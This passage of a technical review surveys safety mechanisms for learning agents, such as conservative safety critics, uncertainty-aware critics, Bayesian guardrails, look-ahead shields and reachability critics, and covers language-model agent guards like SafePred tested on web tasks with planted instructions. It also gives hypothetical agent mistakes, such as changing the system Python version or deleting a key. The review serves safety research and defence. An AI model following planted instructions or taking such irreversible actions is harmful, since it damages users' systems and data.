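The flexible version ties the weight to a running average of the agent's prediction errors. The agent is most cautious at first, when its errors are large, and becomes less cautious as it learns. In the grid world the weight settled at 0.42, because a tenth of all moves went astray at random and the agent couldn't learn to predict them. This agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and reached its goal much faster.

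Mahajan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 28 people, who each met 240 jellyfish in virtual reality and had to touch them or pull back to avoid a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half the right choice avoided a shock 80% of the time. A model with flexible fear fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with constant fear. Direct measures of behaviour showed no statistically significant effect, so the support for flexible fear comes from comparing the models.

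A drop in a danger predictor's average error doesn't show whether it is right to give a high danger score to a place the agent never visits, because the agent collects no data there to test the score. Judging that requires an estimate of how much evidence supports each individual score.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* handles thin evidence by adding to the predicted risk. Besides fitting the recorded outcomes, its training raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data. For actions that are common in both, the two adjustments largely cancel. If the critic were a simple table, minimising this training objective would give

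score = ordinary estimate + α(π/d − 1)

π is how often the current policy chooses the action in that state, d is the action's share of the recorded choices there, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the ordinary estimate is 2% and α is 0.05. If the policy chooses the action 30% of the time but the action makes up 10% of the recorded choices, the score rises to 12%. If both shares are 30%, the score stays at 2%. When π is below d, the score falls below the ordinary estimate, so the adjustment guarantees an overestimate only on average over the policy's own choices.

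When a proposed action scores above the threshold, the agent samples again from its policy, up to 100 times, and takes the action with the lowest score, even if every sample is above the threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between the tolerated failure probability, χ, and the average failure rate in the previous round of training, so it is lower after a round with more failures.

The paper's main theorem says that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

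χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The number δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε is the largest average change in risk the new policy causes in any state. Overestimating risk lowers the bound, and larger policy changes raise it. But the bound can exceed 1, and it then guarantees nothing about a probability. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140, and an overestimate of 0.1 subtracts only 10.

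A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designers shrink χ in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps, the bound grows at most in proportion to that square root, so four times as much training at most doubles it.

The experiments are more informative than the bounds. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method's failure rates were up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe-learning methods, and its rewards were similar or better. A stricter tolerance reduced failures further but slowed learning.

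In principle, this kind of caution can help false alarms persist. An action gets a high score because the record contains few examples of it, and the high score then stops the agent from taking the action and adding more examples. The good rewards suggest that this did little harm in these tasks, perhaps because the agent could succeed without the actions it avoided.

### Separating risk from lack of evidence

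A danger score of 12% could mean that the action is known to be risky, or that it looks safe but is unfamiliar. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) separates these cases. Its safety critic estimates the risk and measures how uncertain that estimate is. A recovery policy takes over if either value exceeds its own threshold.

To get both numbers at once, the network describes a whole distribution of possible risk estimates. It outputs the centre of the distribution, m, and three numbers that describe its spread: ν, α and β. The uncertainty is

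β/(ν(α − 1))

The number ν works like a count of supporting examples. With β = 1 and α = 3, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.05 when ν is 10. In the paper's USB connector task, the uncertainty threshold was 0.45, so the robot would hand over control at 0.5 but carry on at 0.05 if the predicted risk was low. A common alternative is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree, but on the USB task that took 8.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for SEVI.

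When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and then all of 200 recorded runs near a known failure, its uncertainty about that region fell each time, as it should. They then compared the full system with a version that used the same critic but intervened only on predicted risk:

| Task | Success, risk only | Success, risk and uncertainty | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk and uncertainty |
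|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 77% | 81% | 234 | 154 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 63% | 67% | 360 | 310 |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real robot) | 66% | 83% | 32 | 15 |

The USB figures are averages over three training sessions of three hours each. Intervening only on uncertainty also worked less well than the combined rule, which led to 31% fewer unsafe events over all the tasks.

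The full system also raised fewer false alarms. When Shithil and Liu changed the cable layout or added distracting objects to the USB task, it flagged 9% of safe runs, compared with 36% for the risk-only version. A second reason to intervene can only add alarms if the risk threshold stays the same, so the improvement must come partly from a different threshold or some other difference between the versions. The full system still missed 43% of the unsafe runs in those conditions, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee.

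SEVI doesn't break the loop by itself, because its critic learns from recorded demonstrations before the robot starts practising. Interventions became rarer during practice, but Shithil and Liu attribute this to the improving task policy, which is different from the critic learning that a flagged region is safe. SEVI also responds with a takeover whether the critic is uncertain or has strong evidence of danger. Designers could instead send uncertain cases to a person or a simulator for a label, and reserve automatic takeovers for actions with strong evidence of danger.

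### A bound on the true risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask whether a cautious estimate can come with a guarantee. They start with a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true. Each theory has a prior, the probability designers assign it before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the theory's probability given the data so far. Each theory also predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

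The guardrail ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then takes the highest risk predicted by any kept theory as its estimate, and blocks the action if that estimate is above a chosen limit.

Suppose five theories have posteriors of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. The risk of an action under these theories is 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 30% and 90%, respectively.

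| α | Theories kept | Guardrail's risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 30% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 90% |

Weighting each theory's prediction by its posterior probability gives an average risk of 2.3%. If the limit is 5%, a guardrail based on this average would allow the action. The first two settings of α would also allow it, while the last two would block it.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true risk for any action. If the five theories have equal priors of 20% and the designers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.01. Only the last row of the table meets this condition, so the guardrail blocks the action because of a theory that is 99% likely to be wrong.

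To prove this, Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory doesn't grow on average, although data generated by that theory can lower its posterior for a while by chance. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, and that product is more than α. Since the total posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always passes the test and stays on the list. The highest prediction on the list is therefore at least as high as the true theory's prediction. The argument doesn't require independent data, so it still holds when the agent's behaviour changes what it observes.

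A smaller α keeps more theories, which makes it more likely that they include the true one, but also one that overstates the danger. The problem grows with the number of candidate theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and 95% confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten possible actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule, one of 1,024, determined which features brought reward, and each payoff included random noise. If a payoff went above a set limit, an explosion ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

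When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a guardrail based on the average prediction. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%, which were the most important to catch.

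Even a guardrail that knew the hidden rule allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk of explosion per action, because 25 actions at that risk add up to a 93% chance of an explosion.

A practical version would also need a list that contains the true theory and a way to compute the posteriors, and both are hard to get in realistic settings. Bengio and colleagues name overcautiousness as another open problem, since a theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is harmful. Suppose two theories disagree only about one blocked action. The agent's other observations don't change their relative probabilities, so if the theory that wrongly predicts harm is on the list at the start, it can stay there indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. When the mentor safely performs an action that the guardrail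 would block, the theory that predicted harm loses probability.

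## Which harms arrive too late for the predictor to see?

A danger predictor gives a useful warning only if it detects harm while the agent can still avoid it. A predictor with a short horizon therefore warns too late about harm that becomes unavoidable long before it happens. It also misses risks that are tiny at each step but large over a whole task. Even when a catastrophe is inevitable, several published safety critics can flag it at most two to eight steps ahead.

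### The point of no return

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* calls a state irrecoverable if nothing has gone wrong yet but every possible sequence of actions ends in a violation. The point of no return is the last moment before the agent enters such a state. In the paper's example, two cars are approaching a pedestrian. One is so close that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately, while the other still has room to slow down. Neither has hit anyone yet, so a detector that only recognises collisions can't tell them apart.

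An agent driving a car needs to look only as far ahead as the time the car takes to stop. The paper generalises this by assuming that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) makes a similar assumption. The assumption is reasonable for robots that fall over, and in the first paper's tests on simulated walking and running robots, looking 10 steps ahead worked only slightly better than looking 5. But any safety guarantee that rests on this assumption does not cover harm with a long delay.

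Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can prevent it by changing course just before it happens. In the video game Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which the agent can avoid by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point is not always locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

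The human-trained blocker was tested only on locally avoidable catastrophes, which can be prevented just before they happen. Its success in Pong and Space Invaders is therefore no evidence that it could prevent catastrophes that require earlier action. This choice also made labelling easier, because anyone can see that a paddle is about to enter a forbidden zone, but picking out the mistake that will lose a rally takes skill at the game.

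### Choosing a fear radius

Suppose a catastrophe becomes unavoidable m steps before it happens, and engineers label the last k states before it as dangerous. If k is smaller than m, the catastrophe is already unavoidable in every labelled state, so even a correct alarm comes too late to prevent it. If k is larger than m, the labels also cover k − m states from which the agent could still escape, and the predictor may learn to raise false alarms there.

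The best radius is therefore m, but m can vary with speed, even for one robot and one hazard. At one metre a second, the parcel robot needs half a metre to stop, which it covers in 5 steps. At three metres a second, it needs 4.5 metres, which it covers in 15 steps.

| Fear radius | Robot at 1 metre a second (m = 5) | Robot at 3 metres a second (m = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Matches the point of no return | Warns 10 steps too late |
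| 10 | Labels 5 escapable states as dangerous | Warns 5 steps too late |
| 15 | Labels 10 escapable states as dangerous | Matches the point of no return |

The predictor receives the robot's speed as an input, so in principle it could learn a separate boundary for each speed. But labels with a fixed radius record only how many steps were left before the fall, so they don't contain that boundary.

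The right radius also depends on what the agent does after the point of no return. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) assigns each irrecoverable state the smallest number of steps within which a violation is certain, whatever the agent does. This number must cover the slowest path to a violation. If the parcel robot brakes hard just after passing the half-metre mark, it takes almost ten steps to reach the edge instead of five. A radius of 5 then labels only the second half of its slide.

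Lipton and colleagues had this problem with intrinsic fear, their penalty method. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The episode ends in catastrophe if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. When they first tried a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing.

They examined the fear model's scores by hand and found that on the bad runs it predicted danger for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, which was too late to save the pole. They adopted a radius of 20 for this task and kept a radius of 5 for Adventure Seeker, the game on a hill, where a player near the edge can step back.

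A penalty could in theory work even with a short radius, because the agent's estimates of future reward can carry the penalty back to earlier states. But Lipton and colleagues found that intrinsic fear did not seem to help when only doomed states received a score above zero. They report this as a pattern across their experiments and do not systematically compare different radii.

In the more successful Cart-Pole runs, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate scores help the agent by distinguishing mild danger from certain danger. A wide radius can produce them, because the agent sometimes recovers from an escapable state and sometimes doesn't. Similar states then end up in both the safe and the danger buffer, and the network learns a score in between. The extra danger labels from a wide radius therefore do less harm under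 a penalty, which can be small, than under a veto with a low threshold.

Ju and colleagues found the same trade-off with their simulated four-legged robot. A scuffed foot or a bad landing may do no immediate harm but leave the robot unable to recover several steps later. When they varied the prediction horizon, longer horizons were better at preventing these delayed falls, but they made the predictor harder to train and could make it overcautious when conditions differed from those in training.

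### The horizon hidden in a discount

Engineers don't set a fear radius for a safety critic, but the discount factor and the alarm threshold together have the same effect. By the critic's recursive equation, a catastrophe that is certain to happen in k steps scores γᵏ. With a threshold of ε, the critic raises an alarm only if γᵏ is greater than ε, which means

k < ln ε / ln γ

At a threshold of 0.2, a critic with γ = 0.5 flags a certain catastrophe at most 2 steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 it can do so 15 steps ahead, and with γ = 0.99, 160 steps ahead. Published safety critics mostly use low discount factors. The last column of this table applies the formula to their settings:

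| Source | Task | Discount factor | Threshold | Earliest alarm for a certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Second navigation task | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Block with moving arm, planning version | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
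| Srinivasan and colleagues | Bridge between lava pits | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Four-legged walking robot | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps |

The walking robot's episodes last up to 500 steps, so its critic's six-step horizon covers little more than 1% of a full episode. Six steps is the best case, because a fall that is likely but not certain gets a lower score. With the same settings, a 50% chance of a fall scores 0.12 at four steps and 0.08 at five, so the alarm comes at most four steps ahead. If the chance of a fall is below 10%, the critic never raises an alarm, however close the fall is.

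A short horizon can be enough if the agent can stop quickly. In two of the navigation tasks from Thananjeyan and colleagues, the agent's commands set its velocity directly, so it has almost no momentum and needs only a few steps of warning. On a heavy robot that needs 15 steps to stop, the same settings would always raise the alarm too late.

The threshold sets how much risk the agent may take, and it also affects the horizon. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05, their agent stopped using the bridge between the lava pits. With the discount factor of 0.65 that they list for this task, the change also extended the horizon from three steps to six. The agent may have changed its route partly because the critic could detect the lava from further away.

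If danger scores could be computed exactly, a threshold of zero would remove the horizon. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result about reaching safety in deterministic systems. If the agent needs at least N steps to reach a safe region, the best discounted value is βᴺ, where β is the discount factor. This is above zero for any finite N, so a threshold of zero separates the states from which the agent can reach safety from those from which it can't. Likewise, a perfect danger score would be above zero for an inevitable catastrophe, however many steps away it was.

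A learned critic can't use a threshold of zero. The networks that Thananjeyan and colleagues trained end in a sigmoid, whose output is always above zero, so every action would raise an alarm. A very low threshold has a similar problem, because with γ = 0.7 a catastrophe that is certain to happen in 50 steps scores about 0.00000002, far less than a neural network's ordinary errors. A higher discount factor raises the score of distant danger, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that it also blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

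### Exact look-ahead in Atari games

A predictor can miss a catastrophe because its horizon is too short or because its prediction within that horizon is wrong. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) tested a safeguard that doesn't make the second kind of error. The safeguard used the game emulator, rather than a trained predictor, to compute exactly what would happen over the next few steps.

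The study defined 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some were general, such as not losing a life, and others were specific to one game, such as not letting a gun overheat in Assault. The study then ran seven trained agents from 30 starting points per game. Every agent violated 24 of the properties at least once, and only 4 properties held for all the agents.

A bounded-prescience shield is a safeguard that simulates possible continuations before each action. It forbids any action that can't be followed by a safe path of the chosen length, and lets the agent take its highest-ranked remaining action. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

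Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if the agent still had a safe strategy at some point in the ten frames before any violation. Both agents they shielded satisfied all the shallow properties from every starting point with a five-step look-ahead and no retraining. A three-step look-ahead was enough to fix the simple violations. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied from most starting points. The shielded agents earned slightly higher rewards on average.

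But one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the other violated 21. Wrong predictions can't explain these failures, because the look-ahead was exact. Probably, by the time a violation was within five steps, the agent could no longer avoid it. Some properties are also very demanding, such as scoring a strike with every throw in Bowling, so these counts don't show how common late harm is in ordinary tasks.

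Looking further ahead soon requires too much computation. Atari games have up to 18 possible actions at each step, so there are up to 5,832 paths of three steps and about 1.9 million of five. The shield usually avoids searching them all by first checking the path the agent would take anyway. It explores others only if that path leads to a violation, but in the worst case it has to search every path.

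In Bowling, one property requires the player to hit at least one pin. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses. Even if the shield searched only 50 successive choices, there could be more than 10⁶² paths.

### Harm that takes time to appear

Delayed effects also corrupt a predictor's training labels. Suppose engineers train a fear model on the bowling game with a radius of 5, and the ball misses the pins 200 steps after a bad throw. The last five states, in which the ball is already rolling past, go into the danger buffer, while the throw goes into the safe buffer. The predictor therefore learns to treat the bad throw as safe and the harmless final states as dangerous, and more data of the same kind will reinforce this error.

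A radius of 200 steps would include the throw. But if the same predictor also covered hazards that the agent can still avoid five steps in advance, it would label 195 escapable states before each one as dangerous. For the parcel robot, moving at one metre a second, those states span 19.5 metres of usable floor.

A predictor's horizon has to cover the time between the point of no return and the harm, which can be much shorter than the time between the mistake and the harm. Suppose that at noon a language-model agent schedules a clean-up job that will delete important files at midnight. The agent or its user can cancel the job at any time before midnight, so the point of no return is only moments before the harm, and a predictor that checks the list of scheduled jobs at 11.59 p.m. can still prevent the loss.

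### Decisions that can't be undone

Suppose the agent permanently deletes an encryption key that appears to be out of date. Everything keeps working, because only the backups need that key. Three months later a disk fails, and nobody can read the backups. The key can't be recovered, so an alarm shortly before the disk failure would have come too late to save the data.

For such actions, designers can train the predictor to detect irreversible states instead of the eventual harm. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) takes this approach for agents that learn with little human supervision. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, the method penalises it at every step with the lowest possible reward minus a small amount ε, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

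With a discount factor of γ, an action that leads to an irreversible state is then worth (R − ε)/(1 − γ), where R is the lowest possible reward. An agent that stays in reversible states forever receives at least R/(1 − γ), so the reversible choice is always better, however small ε is and however late the harm would come.

A penalty that starts only when the harm happens would have to be far larger than one that starts when the agent becomes committed to it, because only the first has to make up for the delay. The formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives a penalty of about 23,000 per step for a disaster 1,000 steps away, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

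This approach requires designers to identify which states are irreversible, but the agent's logs may not show this. A deleted key looks the same in the logs whether or not a copy exists elsewhere. Many irreversible actions are also harmless or necessary. An agent that handles correspondence has to send emails, which it can't take back. The guard therefore can't block every irreversible action, and still has to judge which ones could lead to serious harm.

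### Small risks that add up

Some dangers build up gradually, but the predictor can measure the buildup. In Assault, each shot heats the gun, and a bar on the screen shows the heat. The player can stop firing just before the gun overheats, so a short horizon is enough even though the heat builds up over many steps.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the player loses a life if the oxygen runs out, and returning to the surface takes time. If the submarine is 30 moves below the surface with enough oxygen for 29, it can no longer be saved. A fear radius of 5, which Lipton and colleagues used for this game, would label only the last five steps of that climb as dangerous. This could be one reason intrinsic fear didn't reduce the number of lives lost in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues don't separate oxygen deaths from collisions with fish, so their results can't confirm it.

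Repeated small risks are harder to detect, because surviving one leaves no trace in the agent's state. Suppose every step of a task carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A predictor with a five-step horizon correctly estimates a risk of 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, at every step, so it never raises an alarm if its threshold is 1%.

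Extending the horizon doesn't solve this problem. At 11 steps, the predicted risk rises to 1.1% and the predictor raises an alarm at every step. The agent, which got no warning with the shorter horizon, still can't tell from the alarms which action to avoid.

Safety critics can overlook much larger repeated risks. If each step carries a risk p, solving the critic's equation gives a constant score of

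γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor γ of 0.7 and an alarm threshold of 0.1, as in the walking-robot task from Srinivasan and colleagues, the risk of catastrophe per step, p, can be as high as 4.7% without raising an alarm. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 steps is 91%. Even with γ raised to 0.99, a risk of 0.1% per step would score 0.09, still below the threshold.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold. But the proof assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, so it doesn't cover small risks that are taken repeatedly. The total probability of failure can also be high when the discounted probability is low, because discounting gives later failures less weight.

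Designers can instead decide how much risk is acceptable over the whole task and divide it among the steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses such a budget. Before each action, a shield checks whether a backup controller could return the system to a region known to be safe, with at most a small chance of failure. The paper proves that if these small chances add up to ε, the total risk over the task stays within ε. The proof assumes that the agent starts in the safe region and that the backup controller can keep it there.

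Dividing a total risk of 1% equally over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. A shield with that limit would reject the actions with a 0.1% risk that the five-step predictor let through. If the designers don't know how long the task will last, they can use limits that shrink over time. For example, they could allow 0.5% on the first step and halve the limit after each step, so the total never exceeds 1%. But by the twentieth step the limit would be about one in 100 million, so the agent could do almost nothing that carries any risk. A more gradual decrease allows more risk on later steps but less on the first few.

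A limit of 0.001% is also hard to verify, since it would take about 300,000 independent trials without harm to show with 95% confidence that an action meets it. A strict limit can't make the task safe if the agent has no safer alternative. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the agent reaches a total risk limit of 1% after ten steps, so it has to finish the task with fewer risky steps or leave it undone.

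## Can the predictor look further ahead and stay reliable?

A predictor can look further ahead, but its distant warnings are less reliable than its near ones. Engineers can extend the horizon by simulating the future with a learned model of the environment, but the model's errors build up with each step. They can also train a critic to estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. In Atari games, combining the two methods reduced violations. For language-model agents, the evidence is mixed, partly because studies measure safety differently.

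### How errors build up in a simulation

A world model predicts what the environment will do after a given action. The bounded-prescience shield for Atari agents used the game's own emulator for this, so its predictions were exact. Most environments have no emulator, so engineers have to train a world model on recorded experience. Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. If the model has an independent 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, 26% of its simulated futures will contain a mistake by step 15, 45% by step 30 and 87% by step 100.

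*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that a system can estimate the chance of staying safe for n steps to within ε if it simulates enough futures and its world model is accurate enough. In every state, the model's probability for any outcome of the next step should be within ε/n of the true probability. For an estimate within 9 percentage points, the model's probabilities can be off by up to 0.6 points per step over 15 steps, but by only 0.3 points over 30.

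Guaranteeing that accuracy takes a lot of data. For small environments, where the model can be a table of counted outcomes, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a bound on the data needed that grows with the square of the look-ahead. Under this bound, in a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, a 30-step look-ahead with 95% confidence requires about 11 million tries of each action in each square, and a 60-step look-ahead requires four times as many. Models often need less data than such worst-case bounds require.

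### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid long simulations by simulating a short stretch and using a critic to estimate the danger beyond it. Their example is a robot in a grid world that can look two squares ahead. It can avoid a vat of acid next to its path, but it doesn't recognise that a conveyor belt further on will carry it into another vat. A critic can learn from experience that the belt is dangerous, so the robot doesn't have to simulate the whole ride.

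The agent has a task policy that pursues the reward and a backup policy that only tries to avoid violations. Both train inside the world model. Before each action in the real game, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 possible futures. Each begins with the proposed action and continues for 15 steps under the task policy.
2. It adds up the predicted cost of violations in each future, and adds the critic's estimate of the cost after the last simulated step.
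3. It counts a future as safe if the total is lower than the cost of one violation at step 30.
4. It allows the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe, which means at most five unsafe ones. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The 99% comes from a tolerated risk of 10%. Goodall and Belardinelli chose to be cautious and subtracted 9 points to allow for errors in the estimate. The shield will therefore usually stop an action with a true risk of 5%, even though that risk is acceptable in principle. Adding the 9 points instead would allow actions with an estimated risk of up to 19%.

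To avoid overcaution, the shield also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* does the opposite and deliberately raises its estimates.

The critic extends the look-ahead from 15 steps to 30, but only for dangers that are almost certain. In an earlier version of the method, the discount factor was 0.999, so a violation at step 30 counts about 97% as much as an immediate one. But the critic estimates an average penalty, so if a simulated future ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards, it adds only about half the penalty for a violation, and the shield classifies that future as safe.

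Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five games for 10 million steps each. The table compares DreamerV3, a standard agent that learns inside a world model, with and without the shield. The penalty version replaces the shield with a penalty for violations, whose weight adjusts during training.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
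|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, from 21% in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. These totals include early training, when the world model, critics and backup policy had learned almost nothing. In Enduro, a driving game, the older agent Rainbow had only 108,000 violations without any safety mechanism, so the choice of agent mattered more there than the shield.

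Scores stayed level or rose, probably because avoiding violations also helps the player win these games. But each result comes from a single run. The earlier version, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), tested two games with an older world model. Its shield cut Seaquest violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. In the later version, the best score rose thirtyfold. The two versions also used slightly different safety rules for Seaquest, so it is hard to tell how the shield affects the score.

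Thirty steps in these games last about two seconds. That is several times the look-ahead of the safety critics in robotics, but it is too short to catch a mistake whose effect appears a minute later.

### Tracking the worst future state

Ordinary safety critics give distant danger a low score because they discount it. A reachability critic instead estimates how bad the worst moment on the path ahead will be. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start with a number h(s) that is above zero when a state breaks a safety rule and zero or below when it doesn't. For a car that must stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front, h could be 10 minus the gap in metres. The critic's value V(s) is the highest h that the agent will meet from state s onwards:

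V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)}

Suppose the gap over five steps is 30, 20, 12, 8 and 15 metres, so h is −20, −10, −2, 2 and −5. Working backwards, V is −5 at the last step and 2 at the fourth, where the violation occurs. V is also 2 at the first three steps because the violation still lies ahead, so the warning is as strong at the first step as at the violation. A safety critic with a discount factor of 0.7 would score the first step only 0.34.

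Yu and colleagues mainly criticize methods that limit a total or average cost. In this example, the average gap is 17 metres, which looks safe, but the car came too close at one moment. The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* adds that any limit above zero permits some violations, and that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior knowledge of the environment.

V depends on the policy. If the agent always chose the actions that keep V lowest, the states with V at or below zero would be exactly those from which it can stay safe forever. The edge of that set is the point of no return. In principle, a reachability critic can locate this edge at any distance, without a fear radius or a tuned threshold. Yu and colleagues report that this approach achieves better final performance and complies better with safety limits than methods that restrict total cost.

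Without a discount, a reachability critic can, like a safety critic, learn values that are consistent with each other but wrong. Adding a discount solves this problem for both. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) uses one to help training converge, and notes that it gives more weight to violations in the near future. This weighting again limits how far ahead the critic can predict.

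The worst moment is also a poor measure once a violation is unavoidable, because V is the same whether the car stays too close for one step or for a hundred. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore switches to a discounted total cost in such states, so the agent does as little damage as possible and returns to safety if it can. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) deliberately keeps the discount. Its penalty is larger when the first violation is more likely or would happen sooner. An ordinary safety critic estimates nearly the same thing.

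Yu and colleagues also assume that each action has only one possible outcome. Their method needs a measure of how close a state is to breaking a rule, such as a distance in metres, and there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that might leak a password.

### Predicting consequences in words

A language-model agent's environment consists of files, web pages and messages, so its world model is often another language model that describes the future in text. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a Python project running and changes the Python version for the whole computer. The project now works, but other programs relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guard that judges only the immediate effect would probably allow the change.

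SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its last seven steps and a list of safety rules. The model writes a short-term prediction of what the screen will show next and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the whole task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating every step in between because long simulations become less accurate and an attack can come at any stage.

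The model then lists the rules that the predicted outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on WASP and OS-Harm with an agent running on GPT-4o. WASP is a set of web tasks with planted instructions, which they count as short-term risks. OS-Harm covers ordinary computer use, and they divided its tasks into short-term risks and long-term risks, such as an agent storing a password as plain text.

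| Tasks | Followed the rules, no guard | Followed the rules, SafePred | Completed, no guard | Completed, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, short-term | 54.8% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 97.6% |
| OS-Harm, short-term | 82.1% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| OS-Harm, long-term | 93.2% | 100% | 22.7% | 25.0% |

The paper lists a completion rate of 35% for the long-term tasks, but that is the rate for all OS-Harm tasks. Its other figures imply a rate of 25% (11 of 44) for the long-term tasks.

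The evidence for SafePred is therefore strongest on tasks where looking far ahead matters least. On the long-term tasks, the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of 44 cases, so SafePred could improve only three. With SafePred, the agent also completed one more task. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, compliance on these tasks fell back to 93%. This suggests that the prediction helps, but a difference of three tasks could be chance.

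SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe recorded WASP steps. Two of the three other guards compared wrongly flagged more, but the third, a general safety classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, flagged only 2.5%.

Two related guards also estimate later harm. Lin and colleagues describe SafeMCP as using a language model to reason ahead about how the environment will respond. Pro2Guard, also called ProbGuard, sorts the agent's situation into hand-designed safety states and estimates the probability of reaching a violation from there. These states make the estimate easy to inspect, but someone has to design new ones for each kind of task.

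### Training a predictor on the steps before harm

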